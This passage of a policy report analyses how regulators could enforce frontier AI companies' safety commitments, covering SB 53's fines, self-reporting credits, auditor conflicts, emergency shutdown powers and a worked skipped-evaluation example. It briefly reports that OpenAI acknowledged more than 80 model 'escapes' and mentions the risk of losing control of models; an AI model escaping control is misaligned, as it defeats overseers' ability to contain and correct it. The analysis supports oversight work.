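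Other promises are almost as easy to check as a relay test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Nine of the 12 developers scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Graduated enforcement could start with promises like these, by checking whether the company ran the test, whether the right person approved the release, and whether the results came out on time. In most cases, a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is too vague to support a fine.

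### Measuring severity

Grid regulators can count how many relays a company missed and for how long. AI has no such agreed scale. None of the 12 frameworks combines the size of a harm with its probability to define how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of that harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how far a skipped test took the company past its own limit.

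*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that the state define levels of danger and illustrate each with tasks a model can do. On the paper's sample scale for autonomy, a Level 3 model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a Level 4 model can automate all AI research at a competitive cost. Each level would trigger fixed duties. A regulator could also use the levels to rank breaches by seriousness, since skipping a test matters more for a model near Level 4.

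If a company skips a test, the regulator doesn't know the model's level, and the company would prefer that the regulator assume a low one. The regulator could presume that the model is one level above the company's last tested model until the company proves otherwise. It could also rely on facts that are easier to establish, such as how long the untested model was available, how many people used it, and whether the company had published the model's weights.

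### Detection and access

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The cases so far fit that prediction. The Midas Project read public documents and found that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems.

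When a company publishes nothing about a safety commitment, outsiders can learn little about whether it kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the voluntary commitments most of them made in 2023. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as a company with none.

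Regulators are likely to notice a missing report but unlikely to notice weak security. If they reduced penalties for self-reported breaches, developers would probably report mostly paperwork breaches, as companies did to the EPA.

Employees could reveal more, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state extend protection to contractors and former employees.

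One part of the job should be easier for a verifier with access inside an AI company than for a grid auditor, because test results, release approvals and server logs are already digital. Checking whether an evaluation took place might take only a few days, with no equivalent of visiting substations. Ensuring that the verifier can report freely is harder. In Stelling and colleagues' study, all 12 developers scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to procedure.

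Evaluators also sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. Auditors rarely admit this in public, which makes the remark more persuasive.

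### Repeated dealings and the top sanction

Grid regulators handle hundreds of possible breaches every six months, so they and the utilities know each other well. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, but they release them often. OpenAI released three between June and September 2026. A regulator would therefore have many chances to reward good conduct and punish bad, provided the same officials handled each case. New York's new office may provide that continuity. California's attorney general enforces through separate lawsuits.

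Repeated dealings also influence a company only if it cares about the future. A developer that expects market leadership to be settled in the next six months may accept years of closer inspection in exchange for an early release, while a utility with a permanent territory has no comparable incentive.

The European Commission can order a model off the market, which is a strong top sanction. The states have no sanction that strong, but on November 18 Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.

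Withdrawing a model is a more believable threat than closing a utility, because customers can usually go back to the previous model or switch to a competitor. But officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before ordering a withdrawal. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wanted strong proof before it would act, and the company had most of the evidence.

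### What a regulator would gain

The strongest reason to give credit for self-reports is that nobody yet knows which AI failures matter most. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Reports of small failures would give them evidence before a large one happens. Nuclear regulators already have decades of records on pumps and valves, so they learn less from another report of a late test.

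California's dispute with OpenAI shows the problem with learning about failures late. By the state's account, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 escapes but gave details of only some. With a confidential log like the one grid companies use, officials could have seen a short description and a risk rating for each escape as it happened. OpenAI would still have had reason to leave out the worst ones, so the state would have needed to check the log against the company's records.

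Much of the information a regulator needs also exists only inside the company. Its engineers know which safeguards were on during a test, what the model did and whether an earlier version behaved the same way. A court can order the company to hand over documents, but the engineers would have little reason to explain them.

Companies can also make repairs quickly if they want to. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can restrict it within hours and run a skipped evaluation within weeks, whereas Entergy needed 21 months to find and test its relays. The exception is a model whose weights the company has published, because the company can't recall downloaded copies. Even when a quick repair is possible, a long legal fight could leave the untested model in use.

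### When the fine becomes a price

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny next to a large developer's revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue near $20 billion earlier in 2026. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). A company earning $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.95 billion for that company, or 1,950 times SB 53's maximum. The EU uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company's actual maximum would be lower.

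Suppose a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue skips an evaluation to release a model two weeks early, and this raises its revenue by 1% during those weeks. The extra revenue is $25 million, and if a fifth of that is profit, the company gains $5 million. With a 25% chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs it $250,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the early release unprofitable.

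The obvious remedy is to raise the maximum penalty as companies grow. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based penalties on a percentage of computing costs, which reflect how much the company invested in the model. Penalties could also be based on revenue, which reflects what the company might gain. Unlike a fixed cap, both measures grow with the business.

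A higher maximum would also affect whether companies report their own breaches. Even if the regulator waives the whole fine for a company that reports, the company still faces follow-on liability L from lawsuits and lost customers. Setting r to zero in the reporting inequality and solving for the chance of detection shows when the company would report:

p ≥ L / (f + L)

| Fine for a concealed breach | L is $10 million | L is $100 million | L is $1 billion |
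|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $100 million | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| $1.95 billion (EU maximum) | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

*Lowest chance of detection at which a developer that cares only about money would report, if reporting removes the whole fine.*

Under SB 53, a developer that expects $100 million in lawsuits would report only if it thought someone would almost certainly find out. The table's bottom row is too optimistic, since the Commission would probably fine a developer far less than the maximum for skipping a test, and the EU AI Act doesn't guarantee a waiver for a company that reports. But the table still shows that a waiver is worth little when the fine is small.

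### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Lawmakers could also reduce L for companies that report by barring plaintiffs from using a self-report as evidence. Plaintiffs could still sue over the breach and prove it in other ways, so an injured person would be no worse off than if the company had stayed silent.

Suppose L is $100 million and the chance of detection is 25%. With a $1 million fine, silence costs the company about $25 million on average, so protection would have to cut a reporting company's liability by three quarters. With a $100 million fine, silence costs $50 million on average, and halving the liability would be enough. Protection alone probably can't cut liability by three quarters, because news of a breach helps plaintiffs find other evidence even if they can't use the report in court. Keeping reports confidential, as the FAA does, would reduce L further.

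### Promising less to avoid a breach

Fining companies for breaking safety commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. SB 53 allows them to do so because it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). Anthropic's thin legal framework may be an early example. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because the framework is easy to satisfy.

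Companies also weaken their promises even when no fine is threatened. Stelling and colleagues compared two 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the later one replaced "would" with "may" in several places and no longer committed to outside testing of safeguards. Google had defined one danger level partly as doubling the pace of AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate, but later removed the figure. Both revisions came before Newsom signed SB 53, although the bill was already under discussion. The companies may have learned that their earlier promises were poorly designed, but they published no explanation that would let outsiders judge.

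A minimum standard would limit how far a company could retreat. Legislators could build one from provisions that developers have already adopted. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 developers would score 51%, nearly three times the median. However, 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and those companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

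According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. That is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to require companies to test for biological weapons risks at all. Ayobami compares AI testing with stress tests at American banks, which once designed their own scenarios. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began to supply the scenarios but still let banks estimate the losses with their own models. An AI regulator could likewise choose the dangers and thresholds and let developers propose the tests.

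A cautious company that promised more than the minimum would still be more exposed to enforcement than its competitors. The regulator could reserve fines for breaches of the minimum and for false statements, and close cases about other broken promises without a fine if the company reports and corrects them. The company would then lose little by promising more.

Lawmakers could also require notice before a company weakens a commitment. SB 53 lets a company publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days afterward. If the company instead had to publish them 30 days before the change took effect, it could not drop a four-week test the day before a release. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it dropped its pause pledge, so explaining such a change is feasible. Lawmakers would need to make an exception for promised tests that turn out to be dangerous to run. A determined company could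 still weaken its commitment after the notice period, but critics, customers and regulators would have time to object.

### When one failure is irreversible

Tit-for-tat enforcement assumes that the regulator will have another chance to act after a breach, but a fine could not undo a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some AI harms could be too large or too permanent for that.

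Fines can still work if they are imposed before harm occurs. The smallest catastrophe that SB 53 defines by property damage would cause just over $1 billion in damage. If skipping an evaluation adds a one in 1,000 chance of such an event, the expected harm is about $1 million, the same as the maximum fine. At one in 100, it is about $10 million. A regulator that fined skipped evaluations, rather than waiting for harm, could act many times before anything went wrong.

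Graduated enforcement works only if the regulator treats a skipped test as serious even when the model later proves harmless. The regulator also needs the power to stop a release when it has good reason to think a model is dangerous. Ayobami suggests licensing models before release, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. Licensing would slow safe models too, so it makes most sense for models with the most dangerous capabilities. Graduated enforcement could then handle the many smaller lapses around the licensing process, as it does at nuclear plants.

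### A skipped evaluation, three ways

Suppose a developer with $65 billion in revenue promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release.

In one version, an employee copies an old checklist that leaves out the test. An engineer notices two days after the release. The company blocks biology questions that the test would have covered, tells the regulator three days later and completes the test within two weeks.

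In another case, the company reports that first lapse but fixes only the checklist for that model. Eight months later, it releases another model untested for the same reason. Staff run the test late and tell nobody outside the company, and a former employee later reveals the lapse.

In the third case, executives know the test is unfinished. They release the model anyway to beat a competitor, and publish a safety report saying the model passed.

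The penalties and conditions below are this report's own illustration, and no legislature has proposed them.

| | Oversight, reported in days | Unreported repeat | Knowing release with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Base penalty of 0.05% of revenue ($32.5 million), waived in full | Twice the base penalty ($65 million) | 1% of revenue ($650 million), plus any profit from the early release |
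| Admission | None required; plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence | Company accepts a public statement of facts but need not admit a violation | Company admits the violation and the false statement, or the case goes to court |
| Remediation | Finish the test within 14 days, restrict the model until then, and check other releases | A dated plan that covers the cause and all recent models, with part of the fine returned if the company meets every date | Withdraw the model until it passes, and get outside approval for every release for two years |
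| Verifier | Company staff outside the release team; the regulator checks a sample | A licensed auditor that the regulator assigns | A monitor that the regulator chooses, with unredacted access |
| SB 53 maximum | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million, if the false statement counts separately |

The base penalty is high enough to deter the early release in the earlier example. At a 25% chance of detection, it costs the company $8.1 million on average, more than the $5 million gain. A false report makes detection less likely, but a $650 million penalty would outweigh that gain even if the chance of detection were one in 100.

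The second company would gain nothing by reporting its repeat breach if it would pay $65 million either way. If reporting reduced the penalty to half the base amount, or $16.25 million, the company would pay as much as it would on average by staying silent, assuming a 25% chance of detection and no lawsuits. If lawsuits are likely, the regulator would have to charge less.

The late test might also reveal that the model does give dangerous help. The company should then have to withdraw or restrict the model, but the penalty for skipping the test should stay the same. If a bad result increased the penalty, a company that discovered it had skipped a test would have a reason not to run it late. Keeping the penalty fixed departs from the NRC's practice, in which a violation's potential consequences affect its severity level.

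Revenue is an imperfect basis for the fine. A company with $400 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, would face a base penalty of $200 million for the same lapse, even if it earned less from the model. Using only AI revenue or computing spending would be fairer, but the company could then dispute how to count it. For a developer at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the base penalty would be $250,000 and the maximum penalty $5 million.

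The larger fines would require new legislation. An attorney general could adopt much of the rest now by publishing a policy on when the office will decline to sue, what it expects in a settlement and who should verify repairs. With fines capped at $1 million, such a policy might bring in reports of small breaches that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

### Where the reform proposals disagree

The main disagreement is over who should write the rules. AEI supports mandated transparency as a starting point, with developers answerable for their own commitments. Singer and colleagues also defend SB 53's approach of trusting companies to design their safety practices and having government verify the results. They trace this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They don't regard the law as final and want stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents.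 Ball advised on their report before he joined OpenAI, and one of its writers has since joined Anthropic.

Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees that SB 53 provides for real verification. The group has the better argument on the law's current text, which requires neither audits nor inspections. But Singer and colleagues are writing about how to implement the law, and verification could improve as California develops its standards for auditors.

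Newsom's experts want the state to set baseline standards that all developers must follow. Licensed outside organizations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. Ayobami would leave less to private organizations and have the state define the danger levels and the actions each one requires. Both proposals would give developers less power to write easy rules, but they depend on officials who understand the technology well enough to set useful ones.

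The experts' plan resembles regulatory markets, an idea proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. As Gallagher describes it, government would define the outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private bodies that work out how to achieve them. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised Newsom.

Competition among auditors could produce better tests, but developers might choose the most lenient auditor. In response, the panel suggests letting the state revoke licenses and considering having officials assign evaluations to auditors, CalMatters reports. Assigning evaluations would remove much of the pressure to please developers. It would also weaken the competition meant to improve the tests, since an auditor with guaranteed work has less reason to find a better method.

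Neither the governor's summary of the recommendations nor CalMatters' longer list includes a credit for self-reporting. The experts recommend shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The FAA's deadline is shorter, but the agency accepts a brief first notice and offers leniency in return. A developer with 48 hours and no promise of leniency might have its lawyers write the report and leave out anything uncertain.

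On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The White House, by contrast, recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.
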